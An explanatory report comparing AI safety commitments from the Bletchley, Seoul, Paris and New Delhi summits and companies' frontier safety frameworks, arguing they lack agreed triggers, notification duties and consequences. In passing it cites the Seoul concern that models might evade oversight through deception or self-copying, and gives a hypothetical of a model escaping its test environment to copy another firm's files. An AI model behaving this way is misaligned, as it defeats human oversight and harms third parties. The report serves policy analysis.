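# AI safety commitments from the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits and their lack of agreed triggers for action

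## The three summits and the parts of an alarm system

Between November 2023 and February 2025, governments and technology companies met at three international summits on artificial intelligence, at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul and in Paris, and issued declarations and promises about the safety of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed today's most capable ones. All of these commitments were voluntary, and the signatories did not agree on what event would oblige anyone to act, whom a developer would have to tell, or what would happen next. The one partial exception is that each company at Seoul agreed to set its own danger thresholds.

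### Why the UK called the first summit

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the first summit on 7 June 2023, a week after dozens of AI experts warned that the technology might endanger humanity as pandemics or nuclear weapons do. Ministers argued in the UK government's announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), that the risks needed internationally coordinated action. They also openly said they wanted Britain to lead, and described its AI industry as the world's third largest.

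The timing also had a technical reason. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, explained it to MPs a week afterwards, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). OpenAI had finished GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of about $60 million. Clifford expected the models of 2024 to have received 10 to 100 times that investment. More investment tends to produce more capable models, but neither governments nor developers could predict what a given model would be able to do.

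In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) pointed out that only the developers were testing their models for safety, and said that governments should not rely on companies "marking their own homework". He wanted a state body, the AI Safety Institute, to test models, but he rejected a "rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something nobody yet fully understood. The host of the first summit therefore wanted outside scrutiny of AI companies but not, at that point, new legal duties for them, and this preference shaped what followed.

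Some ministers had hoped for more. In September 2023 the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that the world needed "almost a smoke alarm" for AI risks. According to The Independent's *Tech Secretary hoping for agreement over AI safety ‘smoke alarm’ at summit*, she hoped the alarm would be part of a treaty, though in the words it quoted she spoke more loosely of "some sort of agreement across nations" and some agreement with companies.

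### Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris

The AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024. Companies also attended the summit, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese firms Alibaba and Tencent. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a list of confirmed attendees, also includes about forty universities, research institutes and civil society groups.

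On the second day, Donelan chaired a session for ministers from all the countries, while Sunak chaired another in which a smaller group of "like-minded" governments discussed safety testing with AI companies. China took part only in the first. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that this was because Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's customers and the testing involved security cooperation that Britain did not have with Beijing, not because of a quarrel. Still, one of the two leading AI powers was absent from the most practical discussion at Bletchley, about who inspects a model before its release.

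In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers announced that South Korea would co-host a "mini virtual Summit" within six months and that France would hold the next full one. The Korean meeting grew somewhat beyond that plan. According to the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024*, the UK and South Korea hosted it together on 21 and 22 May 2024, with a virtual session for leaders on the first day and a meeting of digital ministers in Seoul on the second. The agenda added innovation and inclusivity to safety. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 20 governments as participants, including China's, along with the European Commission, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy economies.

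At Seoul, 16 companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promises about how each would assess and limit the risks of its own models. China attended but did not sign the governments' Seoul Declaration. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024) could not establish why, but suggested that Beijing may have been reluctant to join arrangements it saw as Western-centred.

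France held the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. It was much larger and broader than the earlier summits, with participants from over 100 countries. In *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, Claire Dennis, Ben Clifford and colleagues counted five tracks, including ones on the future of work and culture, with safety covered under "trust". They warned before the summit that the wider scope might dilute the original focus.

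The governments' text from that meeting is the Paris Statement. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories; TechCentral.ie's *More than 60 countries sign AI declaration at Paris summit* (2025) gave a slightly later count of 61 countries. China signed this time, but the United States and the UK did not. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes a British government spokesperson complaining that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, had told delegates that too much regulation could kill the industry. Bletchley therefore remains the only one of the three summits where the United States, the UK and China all signed the same declaration.

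The summit series had no organisation to run it. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) called it an "improvised sequence of summits" and recommended a small, semi-permanent secretariat. The paper considered the informality a strength so far, because it had let governments meet often and quickly. For an alarm system, it is a handicap, because a two-day summit leaves no one in place to receive a warning that comes weeks later.

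The Paris Statement of 2025 is separate from a later document with a confusingly similar name. On 9 November 2026, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the later text with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. The French presidency (Élysée) published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government published the same text as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

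### What a declaration, a promise, a law and a treaty can oblige

Four kinds of instrument come up repeatedly in debates about AI safety, and people often run them together.

In a political declaration, governments announce shared views and intentions. A government that then does nothing breaks no law, and other governments can do little more than complain or raise the matter at the next meeting. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) labels the Paris Statement a "non-binding instrument". Yet the member states' delegations went over drafts at three meetings in January 2025 before they voted unanimously to let the European Commission endorse it. The Council's *End of written procedure* (2025) shows that Italy also recorded a reservation about one initiative in the text. This scrutiny suggests that diplomats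 think even non-binding wording matters.

A voluntary company commitment is a promise by a developer about its own conduct. Its advantage over a declaration is that the company controls the model and can keep the promise directly, for example by delaying a release. But the company can also reinterpret or withdraw the promise, and no regulator can enforce it unless another law, such as one against misleading consumers, covers the breach. Competition makes this a practical concern. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 before release, when it had no serious rival, and Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the commercial pressure to release its successor early would be very large.

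Domestic law can bind companies that have made no voluntary commitments. A legislature can require every developer in its jurisdiction to report certain events, and can specify which office receives the reports, the deadline and the penalty for failing to comply. European Union law works in much the same way across the member states. A legislature can also regulate foreign firms by setting conditions for selling in its market, but it cannot order another government to share a warning.

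That takes a treaty, which binds the states that consent to it, usually by ratifying it after they have signed. There is already a treaty on AI, the "legally binding" Framework Convention that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more member states than the EU, drew up between June 2022 and March 2024. The EU signed it on 5 September 2024 (European Commission, 2025). It addresses the risk that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A treaty generally applies to companies only through the laws that each member state passes to carry it out, and states can decline to join or can leave.

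The summit texts are voluntary, which explains why nobody can enforce them but not why they contain no agreed triggers. Whether a text is binding is separate from whether it is specific. A company could promise, with no legal force, to phone a particular government office within 24 hours of a particular event, while governments could write a treaty so vague that no one could ever say a state had broken it. The next summit in the series, the AI Impact Summit in India, kept to the voluntary form. In its declaration, governments described their charter on access to AI as voluntary and non-binding.

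### The parts of an alarm system

In Donelan's smoke alarm analogy, companies would search for risks and have a response ready, and everyone would know the level of risk at which that response began. The analogy did not include anyone for the companies to tell. A fire alarm in a shared building shows why that matters and what else a working system needs.

In a block of twenty flats with a single staircase, a fire alarm first needs a threshold, in this case a certain density of smoke at the detector. An activation threshold, or trigger, is a condition stated in advance that obliges a named party to act when it is met. Stating the condition in advance matters because, once the kitchen is smoky, the tenant who would have to wake nineteen neighbours has a strong incentive to decide that the smoke is harmless.

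A person or device must also determine whether the threshold has been crossed. A smoke detector does this automatically, but a faint smell of gas on the landing requires a person to decide. If only the tenant with the leaking cooker is entitled to decide, the neighbours depend on that tenant's honesty and sense of smell.

The next part is a notification duty, an obligation to tell a named recipient within a set time. In the building, the bell rings in every flat and a signal goes to the fire brigade within seconds. If the duty specified no recipient or deadline, a tenant could fulfil it by mentioning the fire in a letter to the landlord at the end of the month.

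An alarm is useless if nobody knows what to do when it rings, so the system needs a response protocol, which is an agreed sequence of steps, with named actors, that follows a notification. In a fire, for example, residents take the stairs, a warden counts heads in the car park, and no one goes back in until the fire officer allows it. Finally, there must be consequences for failing to raise the alarm. People tape over detectors because alarms are a nuisance. If the landlord never checks and never fines anyone, careful tenants put up with evacuations that careless ones avoid.

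Suppose instead that each tenant buys a detector, chooses its sensitivity, and has an alarm that can be heard only inside their own flat. Even if some of the detectors are excellent, the family on the top floor won't learn of a fire on the ground floor until the smoke reaches them.

The judge is especially hard to supply for frontier AI. Clifford said in evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that private companies do not know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them adequately. State institutes can bring in that knowledge, but Brookings observed in 2024 that the institutes governments set up around the summits "are not regulators". Making a network of them effective would also require agreement on thresholds for risk.

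### Capability thresholds and incident thresholds

A trigger for action on AI can depend on what a model can do or on something that has happened. A capability threshold is the first kind, and it applies whether or not any harm has occurred. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that governments wanted to learn from testing, among other things, whether a model could help someone plan a biological attack from beginning to end. To turn that question into a threshold, governments would have to specify a test, a score and a duty. For example, a rule could require a developer to withhold a model and inform a named authority within a day if the model can guide a person with no laboratory training through every stage of the planning.

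An incident threshold is triggered by an event, such as harm, a loss of control or a near miss (an event that could have caused serious harm but did not). For example, a model undergoing a security test might escape its isolated computers and copy files from an unrelated company's server. A rule that requires the developer to report any such intrusion is an incident threshold. If an engineer cuts the connection before the model copies anything, that is a near miss, and the rule needs to specify whether the developer must report it.

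The block of flats has both kinds of threshold. A rule that tenants must report more than five litres of petrol in the basement works like a capability threshold, and the smoke detector works like an incident threshold. The petrol rule can prevent a fire, but somebody has to check the basement and agree on what counts as five litres. Smoke is much harder to dispute, but by the time the detector goes off, something is already burning. AI capabilities are harder to measure than petrol because developers cannot predict a new model's abilities and a test may fail to reveal them. For the gravest harms, waiting for an incident may mean acting too late. A sensible system would probably use both kinds of threshold.

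Soon after Bletchley, Greg Clark, the MP who chaired the committee that questioned Clifford, welcomed the companies' agreement to let governments test their models. He told PoliticsHome that a government that found something dangerous would have to act, but that "the mechanism for acting has not been determined". How much of that mechanism did the three summits supply? It would need thresholds, someone to judge whether they had been crossed, rules on whom to tell and how soon, a planned response, and a penalty for failing to report.

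## What governments signed at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

The governments agreed on very little about what would trigger action. They came closest to setting a threshold at Seoul in May 2024, but had dropped the subject by the Paris summit less than nine months later. The wording of their statements matters because a government that "recognises the importance" of something has not committed to doing anything about it.

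### Bletchley: a grave warning and a cautious agenda

The Bletchley Declaration contains the gravest warning from the three summits. Its signatories saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They acknowledged that nobody fully understands these capabilities, which makes them hard to predict.

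The promises that follow are much milder. According to the text published by the UK government, the countries resolved to cooperate "to identify, understand and as appropriate act", working through existing international bodies and future summits. Identifying and understanding are research. Only "act" could mean responding to a danger, and "as appropriate" leaves each government to decide whether, when and how. The declaration uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times but gives no example of a situation in which action would be appropriate.

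In the Bletchley Declaration, governments agreed to identify the risks that concerned them all and build a shared scientific understanding of them. They also agreed to each build "risk-based policies", collaborating as appropriate and accepting that national approaches might differ. Sharing the science while leaving policy to each country is sensible for many purposes, but it works badly as a warning system, because thresholds that differ from country to country give governments no common signal. The declaration comes closest to setting a threshold where it says that governments could make "classifications and categorisations of risk", each according to its own circumstances and laws.

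The countries said developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about their plans for measuring and limiting harmful capabilities. A developer could fully follow that advice by publishing a plan, without ever disclosing its test results.

Participants at Bletchley discussed stronger ideas, which the British hosts listed in the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) as matters for later summits. Several participants thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing. Another suggestion was that governments should sometimes presume a model dangerous until someone had proved it safe, perhaps once it met certain capability thresholds. The model would then have to pass through "gates" before release. Other ideas included testing models early in their training and setting standards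 for how often a machine could "fail or surprise".

A gate of this kind is a capability threshold with a response set in advance. If a model reaches the threshold, its release stops until the required proof is provided. The idea of a trigger was therefore under discussion from the first summit. However, the countries had agreed the declaration on the opening day, and the summary is only the host's account, which does not record how many governments supported the gates.

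The session on safety testing, held without China, went further on notification. *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of what ten countries, the European Union and the companies agreed there, contains a plan for governments to share the outcomes of model evaluations with other countries where the model will be deployed. No other government text from the three summits specifies a sender, a recipient and what is to be sent. But governments only "plan" to share, and only where they can do so "safely, securely and appropriately". The statement sets no deadline and no level of danger at which sharing becomes compulsory, so a government could hold an alarming test result for six months without breaking its commitment. The plan also covers only evaluations, not laboratory accidents.

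### Seoul: three texts in two days

On 21 May 2024, leaders of the same ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration and its annex, a Statement of Intent on the science of AI safety. Ministers of 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer Ministerial Statement the next day. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains all three.

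The Seoul Declaration is the most general, and in it the leaders "affirm", "recognize", "support" and "advocate". They describe safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals" and "note" the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They also support efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes and other institutions, "including supervisory bodies". A supervisory body could judge whether a trigger for action had been reached, but the leaders gave none of these institutions a task.

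The Statement of Intent contains the only reference to AI safety incidents in any government text from the three summits. The leaders listed steps that they "may" take together, such as sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, creating evaluations jointly, and "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents". Monitoring is much weaker than reporting, because a government can monitor incidents through news reports without requiring developers to tell it anything. The leaders also did not define an incident, so one government might count a chatbot's dangerous medical advice while another counted only models that broke into computer networks, and their figures would not be comparable. The statement's purpose was also scientific. The leaders wanted better evidence and an international network of researchers, which would be useful for designing a warning system but would not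 provide warnings.

In paragraph 1.2 of the Seoul Ministerial Statement, ministers recognised that governments had a role in managing the risks of frontier models in their own jurisdictions and an "increasing role" in promoting credible external evaluations of models that could pose severe risks. They also acknowledged that governments shared a role with companies, academics and civil society in identifying thresholds at which the risks "would be severe without appropriate mitigations".

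The last three words of that phrase mean that the ministers' definition concerns the risk a model would pose if nobody had done anything to reduce it. If a model could coach a novice through making a nerve agent with its safeguards removed, it would be over the threshold even if the released version refused every such request. Crossing the threshold would therefore make safeguards essential but would not in itself require the developer to withdraw the model. Someone would still have to decide whether the safeguards were good enough, and the ministers did not settle who. They did list criteria that an assessment "may include", among them a model's capabilities and propensities, the robustness of its safeguards against attack, its foreseeable misuses and its reach.

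Paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4 describe two severe dangers:

- **Weapons.** A model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons.
- **Loss of oversight.** A model might evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, by manipulating and deceiving people, or by copying and adapting itself without explicit human approval.

No other government text in the series is as specific about what to look for, but neither paragraph sets a working threshold. A chemistry textbook also helps people who want to make weapons, so "meaningfully" needs a comparison. Ministers could, for instance, have chosen to compare how often novices complete a laboratory procedure with the model and with an ordinary search engine, and then set how large a difference counts. A threshold for evading oversight is harder still to set, because paragraph 1.4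 covers a model's "capability or propensity" to do so. A tester can measure capability by instructing a model to deceive and seeing whether it succeeds, but measuring propensity requires finding out whether it deceives when nobody has asked it to. The ministers stressed the need for more empirical data on models that can act with little supervision.

The governments left the missing work to paragraph W3, near the end, where they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academia to identify the thresholds and define the capabilities that could pose severe risks, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. This is the only passage in which governments set themselves a date for thresholds. Even if they had done everything in W3, they would have arrived in Paris with only draft thresholds to discuss, and would still have needed to agree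 on them and attach a duty to each before any threshold could trigger action.

The British government presented the result more boldly. Its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, announced that countries were agreeing "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". In it Donelan said: "For countries, we will collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe." The ministers had signed up only to developing proposals for consideration, and those proposals did not arrive on time. China took part in the ministers' discussion in person but did not sign.

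### Paris: the earlier commitments become something to "note"

The Paris AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (February 2025) covers frontier safety in part of one of its six numbered paragraphs. In paragraph 5, the signatories "commend the role" of the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They acknowledged the commitments but did not renew them or promise to carry them out. They undertook only to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity" and to continue work on transparency.

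The statement does not contain the word "threshold". It also does not mention the date in W3 or the dangers that ministers had described at Seoul, namely chemical and biological weapons and the evasion of human oversight.

Governments could be specific in Paris when they wanted to be, and the summit produced a few modest projects that involve concrete work. Nine countries founded a platform for public-interest AI. The statement also covers an observatory for AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories for AI's effects on jobs.

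Thresholds were already missing from a draft dated 30 January, which the news site Transformer published in the week before the summit. Transformer's *Leaked* pointed out the omission and quoted Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, who thought the draft amounted to "effectively nothing except for platitudes". The safety paragraph in the final version is identical to the one in the draft. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who was in Paris, recalled in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that organisations had to present company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, away from the official venue.

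The published list of signatories has 58 numbered entries for states, two of which are Estonia. It also includes international organisations and a few private bodies, among them the university Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face. These bodies could sign the same text as states because signing it created no duty that only a state could perform.

The United States and the UK did not sign the Paris Statement, apparently for opposite reasons. The British government complained about global governance and national security, but told the BBC that it agreed with much of the statement. Downing Street denied that the United States had led it to refuse. Britain signed other Paris agreements, on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it was not boycotting the summit. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed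 with. The government's complaints do fit the text in one respect, because the statement does not indicate how governments would deal with a dangerous model.

The American government gave no formal explanation. The Law Gazette reported that it "declined to set out its reasons", so accounts of its motives rest on press reports and on the speech by Vance, who told delegates that he was not there to talk about AI safety. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the United States reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh cited a report in The Times that the Americans had also insisted on leaving out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. The final statement covers the environment and the UN but not existential risk. If the Americans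 did want that omission, they may not have had to press for it, because Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had already dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer.

### New Delhi: nearly everyone signs

The United States and the UK rejoined the signatories at the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. China and Russia also endorsed its declaration. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that the number of endorsing countries and organisations rose from 88 on 21 February to 91 on 24 February. By the end of April, the endorsers included 92 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India.

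This agreement is much wider, but it covers even less of an alarm system. In the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the section on "Secure and Trusted AI" is two short paragraphs long. The signatories recognised the importance of "security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policies. They also recognised a "Trusted AI Commons", a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses the word "safety". It also doesn't mention the Bletchley and Seoul commitments, which governments had noted in Paris.

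Singh and colleagues counted references to AI safety in the main declaration of each summit and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 at Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi. This crude measure makes the decline look steadier than it was because it leaves out the Seoul Ministerial Statement, where governments came closest to agreeing on a threshold. The substance of their commitments grew stronger between Bletchley and Seoul, then much weaker after Seoul.

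Tejas Bharadwaj, who wrote the collection's essay on safety, fairly credits India with balancing very different national approaches, but this was easier in a text that required nothing of anyone. The United States did not sign out of a new interest in common rules. In a speech at the summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, rejected centralised oversight of AI and urged other countries to build on American technology instead (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Fortune).

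Thirteen companies, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the Indian developer Sarvam AI, also made two voluntary pledges, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments:

- **Usage data.** The companies will analyse how people use their systems and publish anonymised, aggregated findings, to help policymakers understand the effects on jobs, skills and productivity.
- **Multilingual evaluation.** They will strengthen the testing of their models in underrepresented languages and cultural contexts.

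Both pledges are more concrete than most of what governments signed. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) called the languages pledge "clear, albeit nonbinding". The usage pledge resembles a reporting duty, since companies would regularly have to tell outsiders something about their systems, but the information concerns ordinary use. Neither pledge would require a company to disclose a finding that its model could help someone build a biological weapon.

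The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan that any commitments at all were "a good sign" and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said that people in the corridors had discussed loss of control and national security "with greater urgency than ever", but that the official outcome reflected none of this.

### The texts side by side

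The table shows how far each text covers the five parts of an alarm system. "Mentioned" means that the text touches on the subject, "planned" that the signatories intend to supply that part, and "agreed" that they settled who must do what, and when. The marking is generous, so a general word such as "transparency" counts as a mention of notification. Even so, no text is marked "agreed" for any part. The last column is empty because, although the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement use the word "accountability", neither sets a penalty for staying silent.

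| Text | Threshold | Judge | Notification | Response | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Mentioned: "classifications and categorisations of risk" | Mentioned: "relevant public sector capability" | Mentioned: "context-appropriate transparency" | Mentioned: "as appropriate act" | Absent |
| Bletchley safety testing statement (2023) | Mentioned: "potentially harmful capabilities" | Planned: "public sector capability for testing" | Planned: "share the outcomes of these evaluations" | Absent | Absent |
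| Seoul Declaration (2024) | Absent | Mentioned: "supervisory bodies" | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Seoul Statement of Intent (2024) | Mentioned: evaluations and "associated criteria" | Mentioned: "AI Safety Institutes" | Mentioned: "monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents" | Absent | Absent |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | Planned: "identify thresholds" | Mentioned: "credible external evaluations" | Mentioned: "accountability and transparency" | Mentioned: "proactive measures" | Absent |
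| Paris Statement (2025) | Absent | Absent | Mentioned: "continue the work on AI transparency" | Mentioned: "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" | Absent |
| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | Absent | Mentioned: "tools, benchmarks and best practices" | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| New Delhi company pledges (2026) | Absent | Mentioned: companies' own multilingual testing | Mentioned: published data on ordinary use | Absent | Absent |

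## What the companies promised and the thresholds they set for themselves

Companies went further at Seoul than any government did at the summits. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 16 developers promised to set danger thresholds, to plan what they would do if a model crossed one and, in extreme cases, to stop building the model. But each company sets its own threshold, judges whether a model has crossed it and may change it afterwards. None promised to report a crossing by a set deadline.

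### The eight commitments

The original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, which now trades as Z.ai. Four more joined later: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia. The policy archive AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the full text in eight numbered paragraphs.

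In paragraph I, the companies promised to assess the risks of their models throughout each model's life. They must do so before release, but before and during training only "as appropriate". They also promised to consider results from independent testers and governments "as appropriate".

In paragraph II, the companies undertook to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to monitor how close each model comes to them. Ministers used similar language in their Seoul statement a day later, but in the company commitments named parties accepted the task. The companies also agreed that they should explain how they chose each threshold, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and make it possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Each company could base its thresholds on a model's capabilities, an estimate of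 risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, so two companies could both comply with thresholds that nobody can compare.

Governments have two ways to influence these thresholds. Companies should take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and should align the thresholds with any relevant international agreements that those governments have joined. If governments had agreed common thresholds after Seoul, as ministers hoped, the signatories would have had to bring their own into line, but governments agreed none.

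In paragraph III, companies promised to explain how they would keep risks within the thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour or by protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft.

In Paragraph IV, companies promised "explicit processes" for a model that meets or exceeds a threshold, and said they would develop and deploy it further "only if they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not reduce the risk enough. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls this "a strong pre-commitment". It is the closest the summits came to a working trigger, with a condition, a responsible party and a consequence for the model. Its weakness is that the company that paid to train the model also assesses whether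 the safeguards are good enough to release it.

Paragraphs V and VI are housekeeping. Companies promised to keep investing in this work and to assign staff and resources to it.

In Paragraph VII, companies promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the earlier paragraphs, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the more detailed information with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". A company's home government is the government of the country where it has its headquarters. None of the 16 original signatories had its headquarters in Britain, so the British government, which had started the summits and co-hosted this one, was not the home government of any of them. Each company could choose whether to treat Britain as a trusted actor.

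In paragraph VIII, companies agreed to explain "how, if at all" they involve outsiders in assessing their risks, so a company that involves none can comply by saying so.

In the preamble, outside the numbered paragraphs, the companies affirmed a list of good practices that includes "to work toward information sharing". This is the closest they came to a notification duty. They did not specify what they would share, with whom or by when, and a company could work toward sharing without ever sharing anything.

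### Who published a framework, and how good the frameworks are

The signatories promised to publish a safety framework, setting out their thresholds and responses, by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tracks whether they did. METR dates the list to 8 February 2025 and, in its summary, names Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the companies with published policies. METR updates the list, so one or two of these may have published slightly late. Roughly half of the original 16 signatories met the deadline or came close.

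By December 2025, Cohere, Magic, Naver and Nvidia had brought the count to 12 of 20. The eight others were 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR gave partial credit to IBM for summarising its existing governance practices and to Samsung for publishing a framework for AI that runs on its devices. None of the three Chinese signatories had published anything. Neither Zhipu nor Mistral had done so by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine large developers.

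Companies can publish a framework without much effort, though, and the quality varies widely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. It gave a supporting quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

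Nuclear power has had decades to develop its practices, so it is a strict standard for a new industry, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledged. Their score for an imaginary company that adopted the best existing practice from each of its peers is more telling. That company would score 54%, three times the median, without inventing anything. On thresholds, every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, often because it relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. That falls short of paragraph II, in which the companies agreed that it should be possible to tell when a model has crossed a line. The scores cover only what companies wrote down, so they would be too low for a company that does more than it writes and too high for one that ignores its own framework.

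The Future of Life Institute used a different method. It gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, from public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered, and seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew. For safety frameworks, the average grades were:

| Company | Signed at Seoul? | Framework published? | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
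| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as Google | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Yes | No | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F |

The institute campaigns for stricter rules. It took its indicators for this part from SaferAI, the non-profit where Stelling and colleagues did their study, so the two gradings are not fully independent, although different people assigned the marks. In both, Anthropic has the most detailed framework, and even the best frameworks rarely have measurable thresholds. Signing at Seoul is a poor predictor of a company's grade in the table. Alibaba, which never signed, has the same grade as Zhipu and a better one than Mistral, both of which signed.

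### Four companies' thresholds, and one that has none

Biological weapons are the best case for comparison because all four leading Western developers have a threshold for them. The table draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and evidence the Future of Life Institute collected. It covers the companies' voluntary frameworks but not their legal duties.

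| Company | Biological threshold | Who decides | Promise to tell a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of catastrophic potential. A higher threshold covers novel weapons. | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No duty to report a crossing. At the higher threshold, Anthropic will share threat pathways and policy advice with policymakers. |
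| OpenAI | "High" if a model increases the risk of severe harm by existing routes, "Critical" if by new ones | Leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | None |
| Google DeepMind | A "critical capability level" for help with weapons, with an alert threshold set slightly lower | Unclear | Version 3.0 of the framework contains an "aim to share" information about an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. |
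| Meta | "High" if release could substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario | Unclear, with no stated power for the board | Summaries of risks from internal use, "as appropriate" |
| Zhipu | None published | Not published | None published |

None of the four Western companies has published a test score at which a model crosses the company's biological threshold. Some of their thresholds for other risks are more exact. Meta uses benchmark results for some of its cyberattack thresholds. Under one of Anthropic's criteria, AI research counts as automated if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

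The companies also differ on how much harm counts as a disaster. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI defines a catastrophic event as one with more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A model that might help someone kill 500 people would fall within xAI's definition but not OpenAI's. But xAI's lower figure achieves little by itself, because the Future of Life Institute found no procedure that connects crossing a threshold to a decision about release.

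Zhipu answered the institute's survey, and the reviewers credited it with some capacity to respond to incidents. It has joined a Chinese industry commitment to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but has not published any of its own. On the most extreme risks, it defers to government guidance, which the reviewers called "complete passivity".

### When a model reaches the biological threshold

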